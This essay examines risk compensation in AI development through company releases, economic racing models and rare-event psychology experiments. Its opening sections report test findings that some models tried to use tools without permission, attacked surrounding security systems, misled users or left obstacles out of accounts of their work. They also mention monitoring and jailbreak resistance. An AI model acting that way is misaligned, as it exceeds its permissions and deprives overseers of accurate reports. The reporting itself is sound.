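OpenAI then responded to better safeguards in the direction the model predicts. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests disguised to get past its rules, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which tempted models to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI used results like these to justify the release. It also said the initial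 restrictions were stricter than it ultimately wanted and that it would adjust them and widen access. It therefore planned to release more capability as its confidence grew.

Even so, the offset may not have exceeded the safety gain, because Astra may have been safer in ordinary use than GPT-5.6 Sol even after OpenAI released it. The restrictions also mattered a great deal to people looking for security flaws, but much less to people writing software or analysing data. The first release came only four weeks after the August warning. For most uses, OpenAI seems to have been close to its cap.

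### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI went further in late September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), the company had designed the model to work more independently and to keep trying when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes tried to use tools or services without permission, and it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done. Part of the danger thus came from the improvement OpenAI wanted to sell. The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that in safety and alignment "there's always a trade-off".

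OpenAI had planned to release a more capable model but withheld it because of how it behaved in tests. That is much better evidence against the commenter's objection than a four-week delay. However, Origo notes that the company could use the same base for further training, so it had not given up the underlying capability.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) put the interval at nearly two months and reported that the company had used it to establish stronger safeguards. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI had improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach its "High" threshold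 for AI self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Developers paid 20 percent less for it than for GPT-6 Astra, which matters because C includes how widely people use a system.

In a cybersecurity test using recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing on the target in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits at the same time, and acknowledged that this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. This widened the gap between what the model could do and what the public could use it for. In Trammell's terms, that leaves more room for compensation if OpenAI later finds a better safeguard against misuse.

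The new safeguards didn't solve every problem. Infobae reports that, when describing their work, the GPT-6.2 models more often left out obstacles they had encountered, and that in early tests they were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI adjusted the refusal limits and said it was investigating the omissions. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a section on "blocker deception". GPT-6.1 had been shelved partly because it gave misleading accounts of its own work. Perhaps the problem was milder this time, or perhaps the company accepted more of it because other protections had improved. The second explanation would be risk compensation, but we can't tell from the release alone which is right.

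### A fixed bar and a dropped pledge

Companies can also limit compensation by promising to stop. Suppose the developer in Trammell's model commits to deploying a system only if the chance of survival is at least 95 percent. It could then choose a C of only about 0.10 with S = 2, or 0.21 with S = 4. Survival would be 95 percent in both cases, so the increase in C would fully offset the increase in S, as in Wilde's theory of a target level of risk. But survival would be far higher than the 61 or 47 percent the developer would choose without the rule.

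Keeping the promise lowers the developer's expected payoff more as safety work accumulates. When S is 2, the rule lowers the payoff from 1.21 to 1.05. When S is 4, the rule lowers it from 1.89 to 1.14, a loss about four and a half times as large. A developer free to rewrite its own rule would have more reason to do so after a safety breakthrough than before one.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had made a similar promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition concerns rivals, which Trammell's single-developer model leaves out, so the change doesn't show that safety work had tempted Anthropic to relax.

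It does show how little a voluntary commitment may constrain a developer. Anthropic still showed restraint in practice. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares OpenAI's staged release with Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict access to its powerful model, Mythos. Both companies were limiting access in 2026, but each could decide for itself when to lift the limits.

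Across these releases, companies withheld capabilities they could have sold for hacking and for agents that act on their own, so the commenter's objection is out of date for those uses. It may still be right for most others. If so, compensation would be strongest in the areas where a loss of control is most plausible and weak where mistakes matter least.

### A planner who lets risk rise and then fall

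A developer that decides once can't show how risk changes over many decades. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study a planner who makes decisions for a whole society as its technology improves. At each moment the planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption that people may enjoy. Lowering x means giving up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a dangerous production method or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

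hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology. Both exponents are positive, so better technology raises the hazard rate and giving up consumption lowers it. β is larger than α, which means that a society can use new wealth to become safer without consuming less than before.

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them, and they have less to lose in a catastrophe than they will later. The planner gives up nothing for safety, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner eventually starts to spend on safety. Wealth acts rather like a larger k in the one-developer model, making caution more worthwhile.

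Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially, and humanity may survive indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard rate falls too slowly or settles above zero, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think values above 1 fit the economic evidence better.

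In their example, γ is 1.5, technology improves by 2 percent a year and the hazard rate today is about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rate rises for roughly another 25 years, to a little under 0.2 percent, before the planner begins to reduce it. In the long run it falls by 0.4 percent a year, while consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year instead of 2 percent. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent. The researchers chose some of these values to make the pattern easy to see, so the dates and probabilities aren't forecasts.

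The planner can change course without experiencing a catastrophe, but it must know the hazard rate and act on it in everyone's interest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor policy could weaken or reverse their results. They also consider dangers that come from inventing technologies rather than having them, such as running a risky experiment for the first time. For these dangers, faster progress can raise or lower the total risk, depending on whether running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another.

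## Competing developers who share one catastrophe

The developer in Trammell's model works alone and weighs the gain from a more capable system against everything it could lose. When several developers work at once, each still counts only its own loss. Suppose two AI companies are each worth $500 billion. One could earn an extra $7 billion by releasing a system early, but this would add a 1 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies. The risk costs that company $5 billion on average, so it goes ahead. But the risk costs the two companies $10 billion together, which exceeds the gain even before counting the harm to everyone else.

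If the company holds back instead, its rival is $5 billion better off on average without paying anything. A lab gets the benefits of its own speed but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calls this mismatch a hazard externality.

The people outside the companies have even less say. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, but who at least asks the passengers first. Häggström also warns that limiting the risk of each release doesn't limit the total risk. If the limit is a 2 percent chance of ending humanity, and three developers each make 12 releases at that limit, the chance of surviving all 36 is about 48 percent.

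### Racing and pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other industry leaders voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

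Economists and AI researchers had modelled such races before. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. A 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe added time, so competitors racing to implement a risky technology can learn more by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, and safety improves at the same rate whether or not they wait.

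Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, there is a hazard rate, which may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, even if one of them had stayed below the threshold. Until then, each firm earns

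profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

per year. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means staying exactly at the threshold by developing at speed g.

### How a lower hazard can start a race

Suppose that α − β is 0.2, so the profits of two racing firms grow by 20 percent a year. Let g be 0.5, so that pacing firms grow half as fast, and let the firms discount future profits by 25 percent a year. Both start at the threshold, and the hazard rate is the same at any distance above it. The value of a firm, measured in years of its current profit, is then

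value = 1 ÷ (discount rate − profit growth + hazard rate)

If both firms pace, there is no hazard, and each firm is worth 1 ÷ (0.25 − 0.10), or about 6.7. If both race and the hazard is 15 percent a year, each is worth 1 ÷ (0.25 − 0.20 + 0.15), or 5, so both do better by pacing. Suppose a safety measure cuts the hazard above the threshold to 5 percent a year. Racing is then worth 10, compared with 6.7 for pacing. If the firms switch from pacing to racing, the chance of a disaster within ten years rises from zero to 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39 percent.

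The offset formula doesn't work here because the firms were pacing. Nobody was exposed to the hazard the measure reduced, so it had no expected benefit to offset. If the firms had already been racing, the same measure would have cut the ten-year risk from 78 to 39 percent, and they could not have gone faster. The measure therefore helps or harms depending on whether the firms were already racing.

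These values compare a world in which both firms pace with one in which both race, but a firm can't choose for its rival. Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan. They found two cutoffs for the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual hazard. In this example, the effective hazard equals the hazard rate. The last column of the table assumes α = 0.4 and β = 0.2.

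| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; permanent pacing is impossible | Below 10% a year |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both possible | 10% to 20% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; constant racing is impossible | Above 20% a year |

The cutoffs give the same result as the comparison of values. The firms can sustain pacing at 15 percent but not at 5 percent, and even at 15 percent they might be stuck in a race instead.

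There are two cutoffs because the benefit of an extra unit of capability depends on whether the rival also races. A racing firm gains half a unit a year on the threshold, so it takes two years to get one unit further than pacing would have taken it. At a hazard of 15 percent, those two years add 0.30 to the cumulative hazard. One more unit for both firms raises the logarithm of each firm's profit by only 0.2, so both would prefer that they both pace. But a firm that expects its rival to race would lose 0.4 by giving up a unit alone, which is more than 0.30, so it races too. At a hazard of 5 percent, the two years add only 0.10, so firms prefer racing in either case.

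At 5 percent, someone who owned both firms and had to choose between these two plans would also choose racing, so rivalry isn't what ends pacing there. Threats of retaliation can't sustain pacing either, because a firm that breaks away from the threshold is worth at least 10 whatever its rival does. Rivalry matters between the cutoffs, where both firms would be better off pacing but each may race because it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, a leading firm slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows. The leader ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, but that loss is enough to deter it from slowing down.

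The model assumes that the firms know where the threshold is and how large the hazard is, whereas real developers disagree about the size of the risk. It also leaves out development costs and how much firms choose to spend on safety. On the other hand, firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

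### A faster threshold and a smaller hazard

Safety research could also make the threshold rise faster, which has the opposite effect. Suppose the hazard stays at 5 percent but g increases from 0.5 to 0.8. Pacing firms can then grow faster without any risk, so pacing is worth 1 ÷ (0.25 − 0.16), or 11.1, compared with 10 for racing. Getting one unit ahead of the threshold takes five years instead of two, and those five years add 0.25 to the cumulative hazard. Pacing and racing are worth the same when g is 0.75. A research programme that cut the hazard from 15 to 5 percent would therefore leave pacing possible if it also raised g to at least 0.75.

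Changes labelled "safety improvements" can thus push developers in opposite directions. Better containment might lower the chance that a system beyond the threshold causes a disaster, which favours racing. A better understanding of how to train capable systems safely might raise the threshold faster, which favours pacing. Much research probably does some of both, so we can't tell from the label which way developers will respond.

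Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progress raises the threshold almost as fast as the firms can develop, if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. When the hazard grows with distance, firms that discount the future less are more likely to pace, because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous years of a race. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs.

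Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's system only when the rival deploys it, some time after building it. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and a hazard of 15 percent, their formula implies that firms can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about four years. With a hazard of 11 percent, which is still above the lower cutoff, the delay can be no longer than about eight months. A safety measure that lowers the hazard can therefore make pacing more fragile, even when both firms still prefer pacing to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, could shorten the delay.

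### When stopping ends the danger

In the model with a safety threshold, a firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety research catches up. An earlier model by the same economists, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes instead that the risk comes from developing a technology, not from having it. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Once both have stopped, they keep earning and the danger is over.

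A firm has reason to keep developing as long as doing so raises its profit by a larger proportion than the hazard rate. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the technology ends up between two points. The lower is where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything, and the upper is where it would stop if it always wrongly assumed that its rival was about to stop.

A smaller hazard moves both points further out. Suppose that after t years, further development would raise a firm's profit at a yearly rate of 0.6 ÷ (1 + t), whatever its rival has done. The two points then coincide. With a hazard of 15 percent a year, the firms stop after 3 years, having run a 36 percent risk of disaster. A safety measure that cuts the hazard to 5 percent would lower that risk to 14 percent if they still stopped after 3 years. But the lower hazard gives them reason to continue for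 11 years, which raises the risk to 42 percent. The offset is about 1.3, so the measure has made disaster more likely.

The result depends on how quickly the rewards shrink. If the rate is 0.6 × exp(−t), so that the gain from another year falls by almost two thirds each year, the same measure lowers the risk from 19 to 12 percent. The risk would have fallen to 7 percent if the firms hadn't changed their plans, so their response offsets about 40 percent of the reduction.

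In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh show how a mutual pause can fail when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster, because neither expects the other to notice and follow in time. A shorter delay ensures that they eventually stop, but each would rather stop second.

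A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, both firms race until there is a disaster. When it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to the end, and when it is high, racing to the end becomes very unlikely. Better monitoring can at first make things worse for firms with moderate trust, because each loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first.

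### How much the prize matters

Companies also race because the first to arrive may win the market. Gan tried to separate this motive from the hazard externality in a model of three AI labs during a takeoff. The takeoff begins when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Gan assumes that a full-speed takeoff would carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

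The racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would use almost none for it and take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 percent.

A lab in this model delays another month only if doing so reduces the cumulative hazard by at least a threshold amount. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.0025, which equals the monthly loss from waiting. A lab acting alone requires three times as much, 0.0075, because it ignores the danger to the other two labs. If it also hopes to win the market, it requires 0.083.

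If Gan removes only the prize for arriving early, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent. If he removes only the externality, it falls to 33 percent. The prize therefore accounts for 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if removed first, but only 39 percent if removed second. The two motives reinforce each other because a lab that ignores most of the danger gives every benefit of speed more weight. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the externality accounts for slightly more of the gap on average. These shares are not measurements, since Gan chose the strength of the prize so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research.

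The model does show a partial offset. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, the labs' response cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

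Less productive safety research can also speed up the race. When Gan made safety research a quarter less productive than in his main case, the labs spent as much on capability research as the model allowed, and the risk rose to 89 percent. Waiting brings little benefit if safety researchers learn slowly or have already removed most of the danger. Improving safety research can therefore slow the labs down at first and speed them up later.

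One lab's caution helps the others, but much less than a common rule would. When one lab almost stops its capability research, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what a common rule achieves. But if the prize is small compared with the rest of what the rivals stand to lose, a modest slowdown by one lab leads them to speed up.

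Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk only to 54 percent, because the labs move even more computing power into capability research. With the same share and a common rule, the risk would be about 4 percent. The model doesn't include the companies' income from customers during the takeoff, which could give them another reason to move computing power away from research.

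### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and also paid more right away. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

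Only a winner or tied players risked a setback, which would cost them everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table shows the average earnings of players who make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, which is the average length.

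| Maximum risk | Both Safe | You Unsafe, rival Safe | You Safe, rival Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

With a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, as in the racing-only region of the threshold model. At 60 and 90 percent, matching the rival is better, so two players have no reason to switch if they both always choose Safe or both always choose Unsafe. Real players could switch between Safe and Unsafe, which complicates the comparison. When Fernández Domingos and Han simulated players who copied their rival's last move, starting with Unsafe did best at 60 percent and starting with Safe did best at 90 percent.

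The main analysis covered 338 participants. They chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. Participants' general willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

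These figures imply that, for a winner who chose Unsafe as often as the average participant, cutting the maximum risk from 60 to 10 percent lowered the chance of a setback from about 33 to 6.4 percent. If behaviour hadn't changed, it would have fallen to 5.6 percent. The change in behaviour therefore offset only about 3 percent of the expected reduction, and even this may overstate the response. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. When they allowed for nationality and other differences, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

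Rivals seemed to matter more. In one analysis, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. But the link was weaker in the researchers' planned analysis, where it fell just short of statistical significance. Some pairs may simply have settled into similar habits. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. After a round in which both chose Safe, participants who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

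In the experiment, a participant who always chose Safe couldn't suffer a setback, even if the rival took every risk, whereas a rival's catastrophe would destroy even a cautious AI developer. Participants therefore had a reason to be careful that developers lack, yet more than half of the participants' choices were Unsafe.

Participants also chose repeatedly and saw their rival's move after every round, whereas a developer may not learn for months what a competitor has built. But a setback could happen only after the last round, so participants had not experienced one when they made their choices. If they responded to the size of the risk, they were responding to the percentages in the instructions.

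## How people behave when disasters are rare

The players in the race experiment learned the odds of a setback from written instructions, so they made what psychologists call decisions from description. Drivers mostly make decisions from experience, learning the odds by driving and seeing what happens, since hardly anyone looks up the death rate before setting out. The distinction matters for risk compensation because people tend to give a rare event too much weight when they read about it and too little when they have to discover it for themselves.

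### Reading the odds and sampling them

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared decisions based on descriptions with decisions based on experience, using 100 students in Israel. Half of the students read descriptions of pairs of gambles. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, one for each gamble. Pressing a button drew a random outcome from its gamble, and students could press as often as they liked for free before choosing which gamble to play for real. A point was worth 2 cents. Each student faced three of six problems, so 25 people in each group worked on any one problem.

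In the table, the first option always has the slightly higher average payoff.

| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
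| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and always in the direction that would be expected if the sampling group underweighted rare events. Only the gap between 64 and 44 percent was small enough to be due to chance.

The gamble most like a disaster was a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points. Among students who read the odds, 36 percent took it rather than lose 3 points for sure, compared with 72 percent of those who sampled outcomes instead.

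Hertwig and colleagues call this underweighting, a term from prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice. In that theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which may differ from the outcome's probability. A person who underweights a 10 percent chance of a loss chooses as if the chance were smaller, but may still state the probability correctly when asked.

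### Why small samples hide rare events

The students pressed the buttons a median of only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, so many never saw the rare outcome. Of the 25 students who could sample a button with a 10 percent chance of winning 32 points, 18 never saw a win.

Much larger samples can miss rarer events. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening in each round, the chance of seeing none in 100 rounds is

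0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening in each round, then over 100 rounds 37 percent of people would see no disaster, 37 percent would see exactly one, and 26 percent would see two or more. A person would need about 300 rounds to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

When people learn about a rare event from a small number of experiences, more of them underestimate it than overestimate it, even though the average across people is correct. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 percent event. Of these, 285 see the event twice, which is the expected number, 323 see it more often, and 392 see it once or never. In the experiment, 78 percent of the samples contained the rare event less often than its probability implied.

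The students' choices depended heavily on how often they happened to see the loss. Of those who sampled the 32-point loss, 12 saw it less often than its probability would predict, and all 12 gambled. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as predicted, only six gambled.

### A handful of memories

In another version of the experiment, every press counts towards a person's earnings, so people choose and learn at the same time. Hertwig and Erev (2009) review studies of both kinds in *The description–experience gap in risky choice* and find that rare events have too little influence in each. Small samples can't be the whole explanation, because in some studies the experimenters showed people after every round what both options would have paid, and rare events still had too little influence after 100 rounds.

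People may base a choice on only a few of the rounds they have seen. Hertwig and Erev describe a competition in which research teams tried to predict how people would choose in new problems. In all the leading models of decisions from experience, people recall about five outcomes from each option and pick the option that did better in that sample. If an option goes wrong 1 percent of the time, five outcomes recalled at random will include no disaster about 95 percent of the time.

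If people recall recent rounds more readily than old ones, a disaster should therefore have a strong effect for a few rounds and then fade. Hertwig and colleagues found some sign that recent observations count for more. The second half of each student's sample predicted 75 percent of choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half. Later studies found little or no such effect, so it isn't clear how general it is.

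### Three villages

Most of these experiments involve small gambles that affect one person, whereas real disasters strike many people at once. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) studied reactions to disasters in a simplified world on a computer screen. It combined seven experiments, which involved a total of 841 students in Australia and Britain. In each of 400 rounds, participants chose a house in one of three villages, earned points for living there, and lost many points if a disaster struck the house. Participants' points earned them a bonus worth about $2.50.

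Of the three villages, one was safe, one had rare disasters that destroyed nearly everything, and one had frequent disasters that hit only a few houses. The risk to any single house was the same in both dangerous villages. The screen showed these odds throughout, so participants could read the risks as well as learn about them from experience.

| Village | Rounds with a disaster | Houses hit each time | Risk to one house per round | Share of choices, milder damage | Share of choices, severe damage |
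|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None | None | 0 | 41% | 52% |
| Rare, large disasters | 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.9% | 30% | 23% |
| Frequent, small disasters | 1 in 10 | 9% | 0.9% | 29% | 25% |

Houses in the dangerous villages earned about 15 points in a round without a disaster, compared with 10 in the safe village. In half of the rounds, a disaster took away about 541 points, so the average payoff was the same in every village. In the other half, it took away 819 points, and houses in the dangerous villages earned a quarter less on average than those in the safe one. Participants still chose the dangerous villages 48 percent of the time. Someone who spent all 400 rounds in either dangerous village had a 97 percent chance of at least one disaster.

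The two levels of damage allow a rough calculation of the offset. If participants had kept choosing the dangerous villages 48 percent of the time, reducing the damage from 819 to 541 points would have cut the average loss from disasters from 3.54 to 2.34 points a round. But they chose those villages 59 percent of the time when the damage was lower, so the average loss fell only to 2.87 points. Their riskier choices offset a little under half of the expected reduction, far more than the 3 percent in the race experiment.

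Some of the difference may come from experience, because participants in most of the experiments faced the milder damage first. When the damage was mild, all three villages also had the same average payoff, so taking more risk didn't reduce participants' expected earnings.

### What people did after a disaster

During the experiment, 681 participants suffered at least one disaster. In the round after their first, 70 percent moved house, even though they lost a few points by moving. The share that moved fell to 25 percent in the next round and 20 percent in the one after that.

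Many of these moves were to another house in the same village, which left the participant's risk unchanged. About 27 percent of participants who had just suffered their first disaster moved to the safe village.

People were more likely to leave a village after a large disaster than after a small one. In the village with rare, large disasters, 52 percent of the people hit by one left, 31 percent for the safe village and 21 percent for the other dangerous one. In the village with frequent, small disasters, 28 percent left. People who stayed took longer to decide than in the previous round, by about 10 seconds after a large disaster and about 6 seconds after a small one.

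This fits older surveys in which people said they dreaded rare accidents with many victims, such as those at nuclear plants, more than common accidents with few. Fear of a large disaster can itself cause harm. Liang and colleagues cite a study by Gigerenzer, which found that road deaths rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because some Americans drove instead of flying.

The size of a disaster mattered mainly after it had happened. People did not avoid the village with large disasters from the start. They chose the two dangerous villages about equally often, and most had moved between villages before their first disaster.

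Liang and colleagues also looked at near misses, in which a disaster struck the participant's village but not their house. The table shows how much the share of people moving house rose from one round to the next.

| Event | Village with rare, large disasters | Village with frequent, small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hit | 53 points | 45 points |
| Near miss | 14 points | 8 points |
| Disaster in another village | No increase | No increase |

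A near miss prompted some people to move, but a direct hit had at least three times the effect. The near-miss estimate for the village with large disasters rests on only 65 cases, because disasters there spared only one house in ten. People ignored distant disasters, which gave them information about the same kind of danger without harming them. The screen already displayed the true odds, so people had little reason to learn from any disaster, including the ones that made them move.

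About a third of the participants, 261 people, suffered at least three disasters. After their first, 18 percent moved to the safe village, and after their last, 21 percent did. Liang and colleagues see these people as habitual risk-takers who return to danger once the shock has passed. That may be right, but a person had to be in a dangerous village again to suffer a third disaster, so this group leaves out everyone who moved to safety after their first disaster and stayed there.

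### Can more information make people bolder?

In a 2015 article for The Conversation, Ben Newell described an earlier study he had worked on with the same microworld. One group of participants found out only about disasters that hit their own house, another about all those in their own village, and a third about disasters in every village. The group with the most information took the most risks. Newell suggested that a fuller record made it more obvious that nothing bad happens most of the time.

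He also pointed to two cases outside the laboratory. After the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, house sales suggested that new buyers worried less as more information came out about where and how often earthquakes happen. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, people it hadn't affected thought that evacuation was necessary only for higher waves. If people generally reacted this way, publishing safety data could increase risk-taking even when the data were accurate.

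But a later experiment did not reproduce the laboratory result. Some of the same researchers registered their plan in advance and repeated the study with 242 people, twice as many as in the original comparison. Liang and colleagues report that participants who saw the disasters in every village took no more risks than those who saw only the disasters in their own.

Other evidence on written summaries is mixed. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, found that people who repeatedly saw such summaries gave rare events even less weight. In other experiments, a written warning made people more careful. A summary of a mostly uneventful record may reassure people, while a warning draws attention to the bad outcome, but the experiments don't settle whether this explains the difference.

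### Is it the sample or the mind?

People may underweight rare events because they have seen too few of them and respond sensibly to what they have seen, or they may discount rare events even when they have seen the right number. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to make sure that everyone's experience matches the true odds.

Aydogan and Gao (2016), in *Are Black Swans Really Ignored?*, tested 89 students in Rotterdam. Some read the contents of an urn of 20 balls. Others drew all 20 balls, one at a time and without replacement, so the proportions they saw matched the urn exactly. The researchers had first measured how much each student valued different amounts of money, because someone who prefers a sure €1 to a 10 percent chance of €10 may be giving that chance its full weight but valuing €10 at less than ten times €1.

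Students who read the odds tended to overweight a 5 percent chance of the larger prize, while those who drew the balls weighted it about right. Those who drew underweighted a 20 percent chance, but there was little or no evidence that they underweighted chances of 5 or 10 percent. Aydogan and Gao conclude that experience mostly corrects the tendency to overweight rare events but doesn't reverse it.

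They also show that averaging can create a false impression of underweighting. Suppose everyone treats a 10 percent chance as 19 percent and a 20 percent chance as 26 percent. Some people read that an event has a 10 percent chance, while others learn about it by drawing small samples. Half of those who sample never see the event and give it no weight. The other half see it in a fifth of their draws and give it a weight of 26 percent. The average weight among those who sample is 13 percent, well below the 19 percent weight given by those who read the odds, even though everyone has the same attitude to risk.

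Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested several possible causes of the gap in one experiment with 198 people in Nottingham. Each gamble was a deck of 40 cards. One group read the odds. A second turned over every card and could look back at a record of them, and a third turned over every card but had no record. Another group saw only 18 cards, so their samples contained a larger or smaller share of rare cards than the full deck. The table shows the median weight each group gave to a small chance of winning £16.

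| True chance | Read the odds | Saw every card, with a record | Saw every card, no record | Saw too few of the rare cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 9.6% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 14.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% |

People who saw the whole deck and kept a record still overweighted rare events. They apparently did so less than people who read the odds, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Cubitt and colleagues tested each cause separately on people's first choices, the only one with a significant effect was seeing too few rare cards. Memory may also matter, since people without a record gave a 2.5 percent chance significantly less weight than people who read the odds.

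The overall difference between reading and sampling was 9 percentage points, close to the average of about 10 points that Wulff and colleagues found in a review of 80 data sets. Hertwig and colleagues found a difference of 36 points, which is much larger than usual.

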